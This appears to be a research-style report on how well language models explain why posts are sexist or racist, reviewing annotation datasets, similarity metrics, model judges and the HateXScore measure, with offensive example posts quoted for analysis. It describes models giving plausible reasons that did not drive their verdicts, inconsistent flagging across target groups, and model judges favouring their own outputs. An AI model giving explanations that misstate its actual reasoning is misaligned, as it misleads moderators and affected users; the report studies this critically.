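# The reliability of language models' explanations of sexist and racist content

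## What models are asked to explain and what counts as an error

Hate speech is language that attacks or demeans people because of their race, religion, gender or another group trait. Social media companies use automated systems to find it, and for a long time those systems returned only a label, such as "toxic" or "sexist". Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can add a reason in ordinary sentences, called a free-text explanation. For example, a model may label a joke racist and explain that it relies on the stereotype that a certain group is lazy.

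People want these explanations for practical reasons. In *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, the report on a competition in detecting online sexism, Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) argued that a label without an explanation confuses and angers the people whose posts it affects, makes mistakes harder to challenge, and gives moderators little reason to trust the system. In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) suggested showing writers what a draft post implies before they publish it, because some may reconsider.

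*Beyond Binary Classification* (2026), a study of sexist videos, notes that earlier work on sexism detection did not analyse the explanations that models produced, and that such analysis had only recently begun for hate speech. Most of the measurements come from models released between 2020 and early 2025, including GPT-3, ChatGPT, Llama 2 and GPT-4o. Today's models are considerably more capable, so each figure applies only to the model tested.

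### Two meanings of "explanation"

A moderator who sees the label "sexist" on a post can ask why the post is sexist, or why the model called it sexist. The first question is about what the post means, whom it demeans and what harm that does, and a person can answer it without knowing anything about the model. The second is about the computation that produced the label. Even an excellent answer to the first question may not explain the label at all, since the model may have labeled the post because of a single word.

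Research has tended to blur the difference between explaining a post and explaining a model's verdict on it. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviewed 65 datasets of human explanations and described them all as answers to the question of why an input has its label, which fits either meaning. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) called the term "explanation" "overloaded". Prompts add to the confusion because they usually ask for a verdict and a reason together, so the reader gets a sentence about the post and easily mistakes it for an account of how the model reached its verdict.

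*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) gave recent models (DeepSeek, GLM and Hy4) identically worded hateful statements in which only the group changed. When the models failed to flag a statement about women, 56 to 73 percent of the reasons they gave were that it did not target a group or was a personal outburst. Yet they correctly flagged the same wording about a different group, in some cases giving the attack on a group as their reason. The wording alone therefore cannot have determined their decisions, however they explained them.

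In *Is Explanation All You Need?*, Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024) asked 15 AI researchers which kind of explanation they wanted. Eleven (about 73 percent) wanted explanations that fit human reasoning about the text, and three (20 percent) wanted explanations that fit the model's reasoning. A sample this small, made up only of AI researchers, is weak evidence about moderators or ordinary users. It does suggest that most readers will look for an account of the content when a model offers a reason.

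### Target, implication and harm

A full account of sexist or racist content identifies the target group, the implied statement and the reason for harm. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) discusses a mild example, "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". The target group, the people whom the content demeans, is women, specifically those who apply for jobs. The implied statement is that women are less qualified, since hiring more of them would require lower standards only if the women who apply fell short. The reason for harm is what makes that implication damaging. Here it casts doubt on the ability of every woman who applies before anyone has looked at her application, and it makes women already in the job look as if they were hired as a favour.

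*Language is Scary when Over-Analyzed* (2024), a study of implied misogyny, treats the implied statement as a "warrant", the term in argumentation theory for the unstated assumption that connects what someone says to what they want the listener to conclude. Content that demeans a group by hint, stereotype or irony, without slurs or open attack, is called implicit. Explanations of implicit content are the most useful and the hardest to write.

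*HateMirage* (2026) instead divides an explanation into target, intent and implication, but its "implication" is mostly about wider effects on society, which is closer to the reason for harm. In its tests, human raters scored this part of GPT-4's explanations lowest. *Tackling Online Abuse* (2019), a survey of detection methods, also calls for systems to establish the writer's intent. Kirk and colleagues deliberately left motive out of their categories because they considered intent hard to judge without context. That seems the safer choice for explanations too, since a single post can rarely confirm a claim such as "the author wants to humiliate women".

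### What human annotators recorded

Researchers check a model's explanation by comparing it with what people recorded about the same post. A human-written explanation used this way is called a reference explanation. Four English-language datasets matter most here, and their contents differ considerably.

The dataset behind *Social Bias Frames* contains 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and known hate communities. Three crowdworkers from the United States or Canada judged whether each post could offend anyone, whether the writer probably meant to offend, whether it was sexual, and whether it concerned a group or only an individual. Workers who thought a post concerned a group named the group and wrote down the stereotypes in a simple pattern such as "women are ...". They also judged whether the writer might belong to the group, since that can change how a remark comes across. Their answers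 produced about 34,000 pairs of a group and an implied statement. For a joke about being unable to pronounce the names of Korean artists, the pair is "Korean folks" and "have weird names".

These pairs don't include the reasoning that connects the post to the implication. *HARE* (2023), which trained models to write out the intermediate steps, gives the example of a post with the reference "girls are not worthy of equal life". The connection depends on an allusion to a "burlap sack", and readers who miss it will not see how the reference follows. There is also no field for why a post is harmful. Only workers who found a post possibly offensive went on to the questions about groups, so harmless posts have no explanation of why they are harmless.

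*Latent Hatred* concentrates on implicit content. ElSherief and colleagues collected tweets that American hate groups and their followers published between 2015 and 2017. Crowdworkers separated implicit hate from explicit hate and from harmless tweets, and trained research assistants then sorted the implicit tweets into kinds such as irony, white grievance and claims of inferiority. For each of 6,346 implicit tweets, two annotators wrote down the target group and the implied statement, again in a fixed pattern: a group, then "do", "are" or "commit", then the rest of the statement. The pattern makes references easy to compare, but it turns questions, jokes and slogans into flat claims about a group. For the tweet "white revolution is the only solution", the reference is "white people are superior to other races", which is a fair guess at the belief behind the slogan but leaves out the call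 to action.

In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) instead asked annotators to mark words. Their 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, a network popular with the far right, are labelled hateful, offensive or normal. Annotators also recorded the groups targeted and marked the words that could justify the label, between five and six out of about 23 in each hateful or offensive post and none in normal posts. Marked words show where the problem is but do not state it. Someone who marks "lower our standards" in the hiring remark has not said what is wrong with it. Tan concludes that evidence of this sort does not by itself explain a label, because it does not show how the evidence leads to the label. A minor problem is that the person who marked the words was not always the person who had chosen the label, so the marks may record a reason that someone else supplied afterwards.

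The dataset of the sexism competition, EDOS (Explainable Detection of Online Sexism), explains sexist comments with category labels rather than sentences or marked words. For Kirk and colleagues, trained annotators, all of them women, labelled 20,000 comments from Reddit and Gab as sexist or not sexist. About a quarter were sexist, and each of these received one of four categories (threats, derogation, animosity, prejudiced discussion) and one of 11 finer types. For example, "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished" belongs to the category animosity and the type "backhanded gendered compliments". These labels are more informative than "sexist" alone because they identify the kind of sexism, but they don't spell out what the particular comment implies, namely that women are frail. The categories cover only sexism against women, so they exclude racism without a sexist element. Kirk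 and colleagues acknowledged that this is a narrow sense of "explainable" and listed marked words and implied statements among the alternatives.

So none of the four datasets asks annotators to explain in their own words why a particular post is harmful, and a model that explains this well may match nothing in the datasets. All four also start from a label, usually the one most annotators chose. As Wiegreffe and Marasović note, human justifications in such datasets support the label treated as correct, so they don't defend the minority's view.

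The references also vary in quality. In a survey by Di Bonaventura and colleagues, researchers did not rate 38.55 percent of the reference explanations as good. Those references came from *HateXplain* and *Latent Hatred*, but the study had put them into a stock sentence similar to "it contains the following hateful words", and the researchers may have disliked that wording in some cases. Tan gives a more basic reason for caution from psychology, which is that people can often judge a case correctly without being able to explain their judgement, and their reports of their own reasoning can be badly wrong.

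### False, insufficient and fabricated explanations

A sound explanation of the hiring remark might be: "The post implies that women are less qualified than men, because it assumes that hiring more of them would mean lower standards, and so casts doubt on the competence of women as a group." Invented variations on this explanation show the kinds of errors a model can make.

An explanation is false if it misstates what the content says, whom it targets or why it is harmful. "The post is sexist because it demands that companies stop hiring women" is false, since the remark contains no such demand. An explanation is insufficient if it contains no error but leaves out the target, the implication or the reason for harm. "The post is sexist because it is disrespectful to women" would fit thousands of posts and does not help a reader see what is wrong with this one. An explanation is fabricated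 if it refers to words, events or background that neither the content nor the record supports. The record is whatever people have documented about the post, such as its thread or the public history of an organisation it names. "The post is sexist because it attacks the company's new quota for women engineers" is fabricated because no company or quota appears in the post or the record.

A fabricated claim, such as that there is a quota, can turn out to be true. It is still an error because the writer had no basis for it and the reader cannot check it. Such claims reduce an explanation's groundedness, which is the degree to which every claim in it can be verified in the content it explains.

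*Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (Wang, Hee and colleagues, 2023) includes a real tweet suggesting that someone should "maybe ban the nazis" before worrying about the writer's own tweets. When the prompt told GPT-3 to explain why the tweet was hateful, it incorrectly wrote that the tweet plays down the severity of Nazi ideology. When the prompt asked only for the context, GPT-3 wrote that the tweet referred to a recent controversy over Twitter's decision to ban certain abusive users. The tweet mentions no controversy, but three raters gave this answer an average of 4.0 out of 5 for informativeness.

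Insufficiency is harder to define than falsehood because every explanation leaves something out. The three parts (target, implication, reason for harm) are a workable minimum, and other studies use similar criteria. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), 18 annotators scored explanations for relevance, completeness and correctness together. Scores were lower when the system had wrongly flagged a text, because an explanation that justifies a mistaken label has to claim a fault that isn't there. Annotators also complained that explanations sometimes exaggerated how toxic a text was, which is a form of falsehood even when the target and implication are right.

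*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. The sentence about the quota is plausible because it sounds like something a person with inside knowledge would say. The sound explanation of the hiring remark could be unfaithful if the model flagged the post only because it contained the word "women" and then gave a better reason.

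Readers can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but they cannot tell from reading it whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who already understood how the model decided would not need the explanation. Their worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing reason that had no part in the prediction.

Papers define plausibility differently, which matters when comparing their results. Mathew and colleagues measured it as the overlap between the words that mattered to a model and the words that annotators had marked, without requiring readers to find the explanation convincing. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, ties plausibility to whether an explanation is coherent and understandable. Sun also adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps people achieve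 their goal, such as making a correct decision.

### One post, three answers

In a tweet from *Latent Hatred*, a user asks whether identitarianism is "more of a viable future option than the alt right label" and adds that Identity Evropa seems to be going that way. Identitarianism is a far-right ideology from Europe whose supporters want to keep European peoples ethnically distinct. The "alt right" was a loose American movement with white nationalism at its core, and Identity Evropa was an American white supremacist group. The tweet includes none of this background. Its label is implicit hate, and its human reference reads "non-white people are enemies".

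Huang, Kwak and An (2023), in *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, gave the tweet to the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. They asked whether the post was implicitly hateful, requesting a yes or no and a one-sentence reason. They opened a new chat for the tweet, so that earlier conversation could not influence the answers, and collected three responses. One answer was yes, on the grounds that the post discusses a white supremacist group and promotes "a white-centric future". Another was no, on the grounds that the post compares two ideologies and asks for an opinion, without promoting hate towards anyone. The remaining answer was that the matter is unclear, since Identity Evropa has promoted racist views but the post contains nothing hateful. Huang and colleagues counted a yes as plus one, a no as minus one and anything else as zero, so the answers for this tweet add up to zero.

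None of the three reasons is absurd, but each has a weakness. The "yes" answer is right about the group, but "promotes" overstates the tweet, which asks a question. It is also insufficient because it never names the people who would suffer in a white-centric future. The "no" answer describes the literal wording correctly but omits what the two ideologies stand for, which is the only thing that could make the tweet objectionable. A reader who had never heard of them would think the tweet was ordinary political discussion. The "unclear" answer supplies that background. Its groundedness needs careful judgment because the claim about Identity Evropa's views is not in the tweet, but the claim is easy to verify elsewhere and so is not fabricated. Explanations of coded or allusive posts will often need such outside facts, and a rule forbidding them would leave the reader with the "no" answer.

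The human reference does worse than any of the three. Nothing in the tweet calls anyone an enemy. An annotator who knew the movement may have inferred it, but the reference leaves out every step of the inference. If a model had produced the same words, a strict reader would call them insufficient at best. A better explanation might be that the writer treats white nationalism as a respectable programme in need of a good name, and so takes for granted that non-white people do not belong. That explanation shares almost no words with the reference, so any method that rewards similarity to the reference would give it a lower score.

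Whether the tweet should be labelled hateful depends heavily on who is asking. A follower of Identity Evropa would be asking people who share the group's aim about strategy, while a student or a journalist could be asking for information. ElSherief and colleagues took their tweets mainly from the accounts of hate groups and their followers, which makes the hateful reading more likely, but we can't tell from the tweet alone.

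When models and annotators disagree, the label is often doubtful. Kirk and colleagues inspected 100 comments that the ten best systems in their competition had all misclassified, and concluded that 24 were wrongly annotated. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that two reviewers examined 597 posts from *HateXplain* on which a model and the dataset disagreed, and found the label or its boundaries problematic in 335. Both checks covered only disputed posts, so the error rate across the whole datasets must be lower, probably much lower. *HateXScore* (2026) presents a set of measures for the quality of such explanations. When a model contradicted the label and its explanation scored well, the score tended to agree with human judgement, which makes such posts good candidates for rechecking by annotators.

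## How explanations are compared with human annotations

The quickest way to check a model's explanation is to use a program that measures how closely it resembles a reference explanation. The program can process thousands of explanations in seconds, but an explanation can resemble the reference and still be false. Researchers therefore also ask people to rate explanations, apply readability formulas, use a second model to judge the first model's explanations, or run automatic checks on the quotations in an explanation and on who is named in it.

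### Similarity to a reference explanation

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, calculates what proportion of the single words and the two-, three- and four-word sequences in the model's text also occur in the reference, with a separate proportion for each length. The score is the geometric mean of the four proportions, reduced if the model's text is shorter than the reference. ROUGE comes from research on summaries and gives more weight to how much of the reference reappears in the model's text. Its simplest version compares single words, and researchers often report it as F1, which balances the proportions of matching words in the model's text and in the reference.

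Suppose the reference for the remark "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" is "women are less qualified than men". One model explains it correctly in different words, and another gets it backwards:

| Explanation | Words shared with the reference | ROUGE (single words) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "female applicants are not as competent" (correct) | 1 of 6 | 0.17 | 0 |
| "men are less qualified than women" (false) | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

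The correct paraphrase shares only the word "are" with the reference, and no pair of words, so its basic BLEU score is zero. The false sentence shares all six words, three of the five pairs, two of the four triples and one of the three four-word sequences. Its BLEU score is the fourth root of 1 × 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3, or 0.56.

Two other measures are designed to depend less on exact wording. METEOR also counts synonyms and different forms of the same word as matches, and lowers the score when the matches are scattered. BERTScore uses a language model called BERT to turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in the sentence. It then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. This gives the correct paraphrase some credit for "female applicants". It probably wouldn't lower the false sentence's score much, because that sentence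 has the same words in similar surroundings.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested how well such automatic measures match the judgement of their 15 AI researchers. They ranked a set of systems by the researchers' scores and again by each measure, then compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Measure | *Latent Hatred* | *HateXplain* |
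|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| METEOR | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| ROUGE | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| BLEU | 0.27 | 0.11 |

BERTScore did best on both datasets and BLEU did worst, but the correlations concern whole systems, not single explanations. The study tested about 14 systems, made by combining four models (Flan-Alpaca, Flan-T5, mT0 and Llama 2) with different ways of prompting or training them. A correlation of 0.91 means that BERTScore ranked these systems in nearly the same order as the researchers did. It doesn't mean that BERTScore can be used to judge whether a particular explanation is right. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) makes the same point about an earlier study of replies to hate speech, in which a strong correlation also concerned rankings of systems.

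The design may also have raised the correlations. The researchers rated each explanation from 1 to 3 by comparing it with the reference, so their scores partly measured similarity to it. Those scores would probably have correlated less with BERTScore if the researchers had judged each explanation against the post alone.

The measures also give very different scores. For Flan-Alpaca without examples in the prompt, BERTScore was above 0.70, METEOR below 0.20 and BLEU below 0.03. BERTScore tended to be higher than the human ratings, and the other measures lower. Di Bonaventura and colleagues recommend combining several measures when human evaluation is impossible, and suggest that the true quality lies between BERTScore and BLEU. That range is too wide to help much in deciding whether to trust an explanation.

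A more basic problem is that a reference records only one good answer. *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues, 2022) points out that valid explanations can differ in their reasoning as well as their wording. If a post is harmful for more than one reason, an explanation that gives a valid reason missing from the reference will score lower. *HARM* (Vecchi, Britto and colleagues, 2026) also cites research that found racial, gender and religious bias in measures like BERTScore, which is a concern when they are used to judge explanations of racism and sexism.

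Similarity measures can therefore show that a system's explanations are often off topic, or that training has brought their wording closer to the human references. They can't reliably detect when an explanation reverses who is targeted or makes up a detail.

### Ratings and checklists

People can recognise a correct paraphrase, so many studies ask them to score explanations on a scale. In *Beyond Binary Classification*, three experts each wrote explanations of 35 to 50 words for 35 Spanish-language videos. They then rated explanations by the other experts and by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without knowing who had written each one and only for videos they had not explained themselves. They used a five-point scale for relevance (whether the explanation addresses the video and its label), informativeness (whether it adds something useful) and groundedness (whether the video supports its claims).

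The only statistically significant difference was that one expert rated the human explanations higher for relevance. This is a good result for Claude, but it doesn't prove that Claude's explanations were as good as the human ones, since a study with three raters and 100 videos can easily miss a small difference.

Average ratings can also hide what each explanation lacks. In one video, the speaker lists supposed male privileges that are really disadvantages. The human explanation names them (men do riskier jobs, retire later and often lose custody of their children) but says little about why the video is sexist. Claude's explanation leaves out most of these details but notes that the video plays down the inequalities women face. The two could receive the same average rating, even though a viewer could verify the human explanation more easily and Claude's comes closer to explaining why the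 video is harmful.

The choice of raters can greatly affect how much they agree. Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, wanted ratings of 300 human-written explanations, including 100 from *Latent Hatred*, for informativeness and clarity on a seven-point scale. They first hired crowdworkers with excellent records, whose agreement was only 0.139 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then trained graduate students, who had to pass a test before rating. Agreement rose to 0.721 overall and 0.676 for the explanations of implicit hate. Some of that improvement may have come from the students learning the researchers' standard.

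An explanation can be informative and clear even if it is false. For example, raters found a GPT-3 explanation informative even though it described an invented Twitter controversy. A checklist of errors can measure truth directly only if raters fill it in for each explanation. Di Bonaventura and colleagues instead asked participants which kind of error they had noticed most often, and the most common answer was logical errors. These answers reflect overall impressions, so they can't be used to count how many explanations contained an error.

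Kunz and colleagues did use a checklist for each explanation, with five yes-or-no questions:

- Is it a well-formed sentence?
- Does it support the answer?
- Is it factually correct?
- Does it give a valid line of reasoning?
- Does it add new information?

Researchers tested whether explanations that people rate highly are also more useful for answering multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The explanations came from two versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. One version only wrote explanations, while the other also chose answers. Raters found valid reasoning in 28.5 percent of the first version's explanations and 10.7 percent of the second's. The researchers then trained a separate program to answer the questions using these explanations. It answered 33.8 percent of questions correctly without explanations, 46.0 percent with the better-rated ones and 46.8 percent with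 the worse-rated ones. The ratings therefore did not predict which explanations would help more.

In this finding, "useful" means useful to a small program. Of the second version's explanations that added new information, 64 percent were factually wrong, and Kunz and colleagues suspect that the program still benefited from words that hinted at the right answer. The same explanations could mislead a moderator. The study did not involve hate speech or human users, so it doesn't show that ratings are worthless for moderation. It is a good reason to test usefulness separately, with the people and task the explanations are meant for.

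### Readability formulas and model judges

In *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?*, Liu and Chu (2025) had six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, explain why certain scenarios showed social bias. They then measured how readable the explanations were and how often other models agreed with them.

For readability they used three standard formulas based on the length of sentences and words. One of them, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

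grade level = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

"Women are less qualified than men" has six words and nine syllables, so its grade level is 2.34 + 17.7 − 15.59 = 4.45. "Men are less qualified than women" has the same words and therefore the same grade level. A readability formula can show that an explanation is too difficult for its audience, but the score doesn't depend on what the sentences mean.

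To measure agreement, Liu and Chu gave a second model the scenario and the explanation and asked whether it agreed. The score is the share of explanations it agreed with. A wrong explanation can count as agreement if both models make the same error. For example, if both misidentify a joke about Sikhs as one about Muslims, the second will agree with the first one's explanation.

Another reason to doubt the score is that it depends at least partly on which model is the judge. Each model ranked its own explanations higher than the other models did, and this preference was strongest for DeepSeek-R1, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. GPT-3.5-turbo also agreed significantly less often than the other judges, while it made no significant difference which model had written the explanations.

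More readable explanations can also get lower agreement. Liu and Chu trained small models on GPT-4o's explanations, and the small models wrote explanations that were easier to read but less convincing to the judge. Agreement, which does not measure whether an explanation is true, was 91 percent for GPT-4o's explanations and 20.5 percent for those of the smallest version of GPT-2.

In another, more informative test, they showed GPT-4 an explanation along with four similar scenarios and asked which one it explained. GPT-4 chose correctly in 96.6 percent of cases. This test can expose insufficient explanations, since they tend to fit several scenarios equally well, but a false explanation would still pass if it mentioned enough details of the right scenario.

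Researchers can also ask a model to rate an explanation's quality. Huang and colleagues gave their 300 explanations to a May 2023 version of ChatGPT, which rated them in two hours for $2, while the students' ratings had taken 30 hours and cost $450. ChatGPT's ratings correlated well with the students' (0.64 to 0.89, depending on the dataset and scale), though less well for implicit hate. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "low" and "high", ChatGPT scored 0.97 for informativeness and 0.95 for clarity on the explanations of implicit hate, where 1 is a perfect match. These scores were about the same as the study's baseline, which reached 0.96 on both, probably because the students had rated most of these explanations highly.

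Vecchi and colleagues found that model judges can penalise details that people want. They had four models from 2024 and 2025 write three explanations for each of about 31,000 posts from the *Social Bias Frames* dataset. The models wrote the first explanation from the post alone, the second from the post and whether annotators considered it offensive, and the third from all of this plus the target group and stereotype that annotators had written down. Crowdworkers ranked the explanations of 200 posts by how faithfully they explained the post. On average they preferred the third kind, with a mean rank of 1.82, against 1.99 for the second and 2.18 for the first.

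This preference was far from universal. For offensive posts, people preferred the third explanation to the first in 60 percent of cases, and they ranked the explanations in the full expected order for only 21 percent of these posts, compared with about 17 percent by chance. Even so, the automatic judges differed clearly from people. The same four models, acting as judges, scored the third explanation above the first in only 18 percent of comparisons. ArmoRM, a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people will prefer), did so in 49 percent. Sanitised explanations, which avoid offensive language, received 37 percent higher rewards on average.

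This is probably because developers train these models to avoid offensive language, and an explanation that spells out a racist stereotype contains some. Such a judge will rate an insufficient explanation like "the post demeans a group" above one that names the group and the stereotype. Vecchi and colleagues built their own judge, HARM, which rated the third explanation above the first in 87 percent of comparisons. But they had trained it on exactly this order, so the result doesn't show that it can identify a true explanation.

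### HateXScore: four automatic checks

Hu and Lee designed *HateXScore* to evaluate an explanation without a reference. A program checks four components, each of which gets a value from 0 to 1:

- Conclusion: 1 if the explanation states whether the text is hateful, otherwise 0. The program looks for phrases such as "text is hateful".
- Quotation faithfulness: how much the words quoted in the explanation matter to the model's verdict. The value is 0 if the explanation quotes nothing or simply repeats the whole text.
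- Group identification: 1 if the explanation names a group from a fixed list, otherwise 0. If the text is hateful, the explanation must also connect the group to the hateful content.
- Consistency: 1 if the verdict fits the values for quotation and group, otherwise 0. A verdict of "hateful" passes if quotation faithfulness is at least 0.3 and group identification is 1. A verdict of "non-hateful" passes if quotation faithfulness is below 0.3 and group identification is 0.

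The second component relies on a masking test. The program records the probability that the model assigns to the text being hateful, replaces the quoted words with a blank, and records the probability again:

- for a verdict of "hateful", quotation faithfulness = |p(original) − p(masked)|
- for a verdict of "non-hateful", quotation faithfulness = 1 − |p(original) − p(masked)|

The final score is the plain average:

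HateXScore = (conclusion + quotation faithfulness + group identification + consistency) / 4

Suppose a model gives the hiring remark a 0.9 probability of being hateful, and its explanation quotes "lower our standards" and names women as the target. If the probability drops to 0.3 without the quoted words, quotation faithfulness is 0.6. If the other three components are each 1, the score is (1 + 0.6 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.9. If the probability drops only to 0.85, the quotation had little influence on the verdict. Quotation faithfulness is then 0.05, consistency falls to 0, and the score is 0.51.

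The masking test can show when a model quotes one phrase but reacts to another, such as the word "women". It is less suited to irony and hints, where the insult often comes from the whole sentence rather than a single phrase. Hu and Lee acknowledge that their method of finding and masking quotations can fail on figurative language.

Hu and Lee tested seven models on six datasets. On *HateXplain*, GPT-4o's score was (1.000 + 0.677 + 0.980 + 0.866) / 4 = 0.881. The table gives GPT-4o's results on all six datasets. HateCheck is a set of test cases for hate speech detectors, and HASOC is a collection of social media posts that Hu and Lee treat as mostly implicit. ToxiCN is in Chinese and KOLD is in Korean. Accuracy is the proportion of verdicts that match the dataset's labels.

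| Dataset | Quotation | Group | Consistency | HateXScore | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HateXplain* | 0.677 | 0.980 | 0.866 | 0.881 | 0.766 |
| HateCheck | 0.813 | 0.889 | 0.900 | 0.901 | 0.922 |
| *Latent Hatred* | 0.677 | 0.776 | 0.861 | 0.829 | 0.723 |
| HASOC | 0.850 | 0.527 | 0.949 | 0.832 | 0.562 |
| ToxiCN | 0.774 | 0.923 | 0.925 | 0.906 | 0.686 |
| KOLD | 0.792 | 0.997 | 0.980 | 0.942 | 0.741 |

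GPT-4o did equally well at quoting on *HateXplain*, where hate is mostly explicit, and on *Latent Hatred*, where it is implicit. The gap between the two datasets is almost entirely in group identification, where its score fell from 0.980 on *HateXplain* to 0.776 on *Latent Hatred*, probably because implicit posts often don't name the group they demean.

Accurate models did not always explain their verdicts well. On *HateXplain*, Mistral 7B was slightly more accurate than Llama 8B (0.670 against 0.635), but its HateXScore was 0.583, compared with Llama's 0.827. Much of the difference came from the masking test, because the words that Mistral quoted usually had little effect on its verdict. Larger models did not necessarily score higher either. On the same dataset, Gemma 27B scored 0.723 and Gemma 9B scored 0.732.

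Three experts in hate speech moderation assessed 600 of GPT-4o's explanations in English and Chinese. They decided whether each explanation quoted relevant words that affected the verdict, and whether it named the right group. Hu and Lee converted the program's values to yes or no and treated the program as a fourth rater. Agreement among the four, measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.783 for quotations and 0.746 for groups. Among the three experts alone, it was 0.758 and 0.731, so the program agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

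That result is strong, but it is limited because the experts couldn't see how GPT-4o's probabilities changed when words were removed. They could only judge from reading whether a quotation seemed important, which is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

The experts also decided whether each text was hateful. When GPT-4o had contradicted the dataset's label, they sided with GPT-4o in 74.8 percent of cases where its explanation scored above 0.5, and with the dataset in 77.3 percent of cases where it scored 0.5 or less. Hu and Lee conclude that the score can help find doubtful labels. They may well be right, but the experts saw GPT-4o's reasoning before they made their own decisions. A well-written explanation may have persuaded some of them, and the experiment can't separate persuasion from the correction of bad labels. A second group of experts who saw only the texts would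 have made that possible.

### Where HateXScore goes wrong

None of the four components checks whether the explanation is true. Hu and Lee discuss a post that describes the Klan as despicable and says that calling them "white trash" is an insult to styrofoam. The model explained that "white trash" is a slur against white people and that the post is therefore hateful. This explanation scored a perfect 1.0, although it is a poor reading of the post, which plainly attacks a white supremacist organisation and is labelled non-hateful in the dataset. When Hu and Lee changed the quotation to "white bubble", or removed the reference to white people, the score fell to 0.5 because the explanation had become less complete.

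The group component passes if the explanation names any group on the list. Under the printed formula, replacing "white people" with "Muslims" in that explanation would leave the score at 1.0, because the program never compares the group with an annotated target. Hu and Lee mention the related weakness that an explanation of a post attacking several groups needs to name only one of them.

A more serious problem for sexism is that the default English list, as printed, has no word for women, although it has entries for lesbian, gay and bisexual people. Hu and Lee based this list on the United Nations' description of the targets of hate. If the program uses it, a correct explanation of the hiring remark gets 0 for group identification and therefore also 0 for consistency, so its score drops from 0.9 to (1 + 0.6 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.4. The Korean and Chinese lists include women, as does an alternative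 English list based on Meta's policy. For sexist content in English, it would be better to use HateXScore with a different list or write a new one.

The average also counts some errors twice. Consistency depends entirely on the verdict and two other components, so an explanation that fails to name a group usually loses half its points. The conclusion component adds little information, because nearly every explanation in English stated a conclusion. If the average included only quotation faithfulness and group identification, GPT-4o would score 0.83 on *HateXplain* instead of 0.881. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2026) describes a more demanding consistency test, in which models answer questions about how their reasons relate to each other and to their verdict. Llama models and a small Ministral model gave plausible explanations at first but often answered these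 questions inconsistently or irrelevantly.

The printed formulas also conflict when the verdict is "non-hateful". Quotation faithfulness is then high if masking the quoted words has little effect on the verdict, which makes sense for harmless words. But consistency requires quotation faithfulness below 0.3, so an explanation with high quotation faithfulness fails consistency. An explanation that names a group also fails consistency, even though naming one earns a point. As a result, no explanation of a non-hateful verdict can score more than 0.75.

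Yet some of the published results are higher. In an additional experiment, Hu and Lee showed GPT-4o two examples before each task, and it scored 0.933 on HASOC with an accuracy of 0.504 and an F1 of 0.057. HASOC has 807 hateful posts and 785 others, so GPT-4o must have labeled only about 30 posts hateful. Almost all its explanations must therefore have supported a non-hateful verdict, and under the printed formulas their average could not have come near 0.933. The program evidently calculates something different from what the paper describes. The appendix doesn't clear this up, because its table and text disagree. For a post demanding a 75 percent cut in immigration, the table gives 0 for quotation faithfulness and 1 for group identification, while the text gives 1 and 0.

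By the same calculation, GPT-4o recognised only about 24 of the 807 hateful posts in that experiment, but received one of the highest scores in the study. A platform that chose its moderation system by HateXScore alone could therefore choose one that explains its decisions neatly but misses almost all the hate speech.

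## How often explanations are false, insufficient or fabricated

Researchers have published many figures on the quality of free-text explanations, but few show what share contain an error. Most are average ratings on a five-point scale. Others give the share of survey participants who noticed a certain kind of error, or the share of complaints in each category. The rate of false explanations can be estimated indirectly from wrongly flagged posts, because a system that wrongly flags a post has to justify a fault that isn't there. Between 4 and 25 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's flags were wrong, depending on the language. The evidence on fabricated explanations is limited to examples and small samples.

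### What the percentages count

The studies use different names for errors, so this section groups them as false, insufficient or fabricated explanations. Two of the studies concern memes. In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three master's students to rate explanations of hateful memes. In *I Came, I Saw, I Explained*, Zhou, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) rated explanations of irony, metaphor and other non-literal meaning in 90 memes. Not all of these were hateful, but a third came from a collection of political memes posted on 4chan. The researchers checked 30 memes from that collection and considered 17 potentially offensive.

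| Study | False | Insufficient | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di Bonaventura and colleagues | logical errors | vagueness | hallucination |
| *Explain the Flag* | incorrect details | too vague | no separate label |
| *Beyond Binary Classification* | no separate measure | low informativeness | low groundedness |
| Wang and colleagues | low soundness | low informativeness | no measure |
| Xu and colleagues | low soundness | low informativeness | no measure |
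| Zhou and colleagues | low correctness | low relevance or completeness | low faithfulness |

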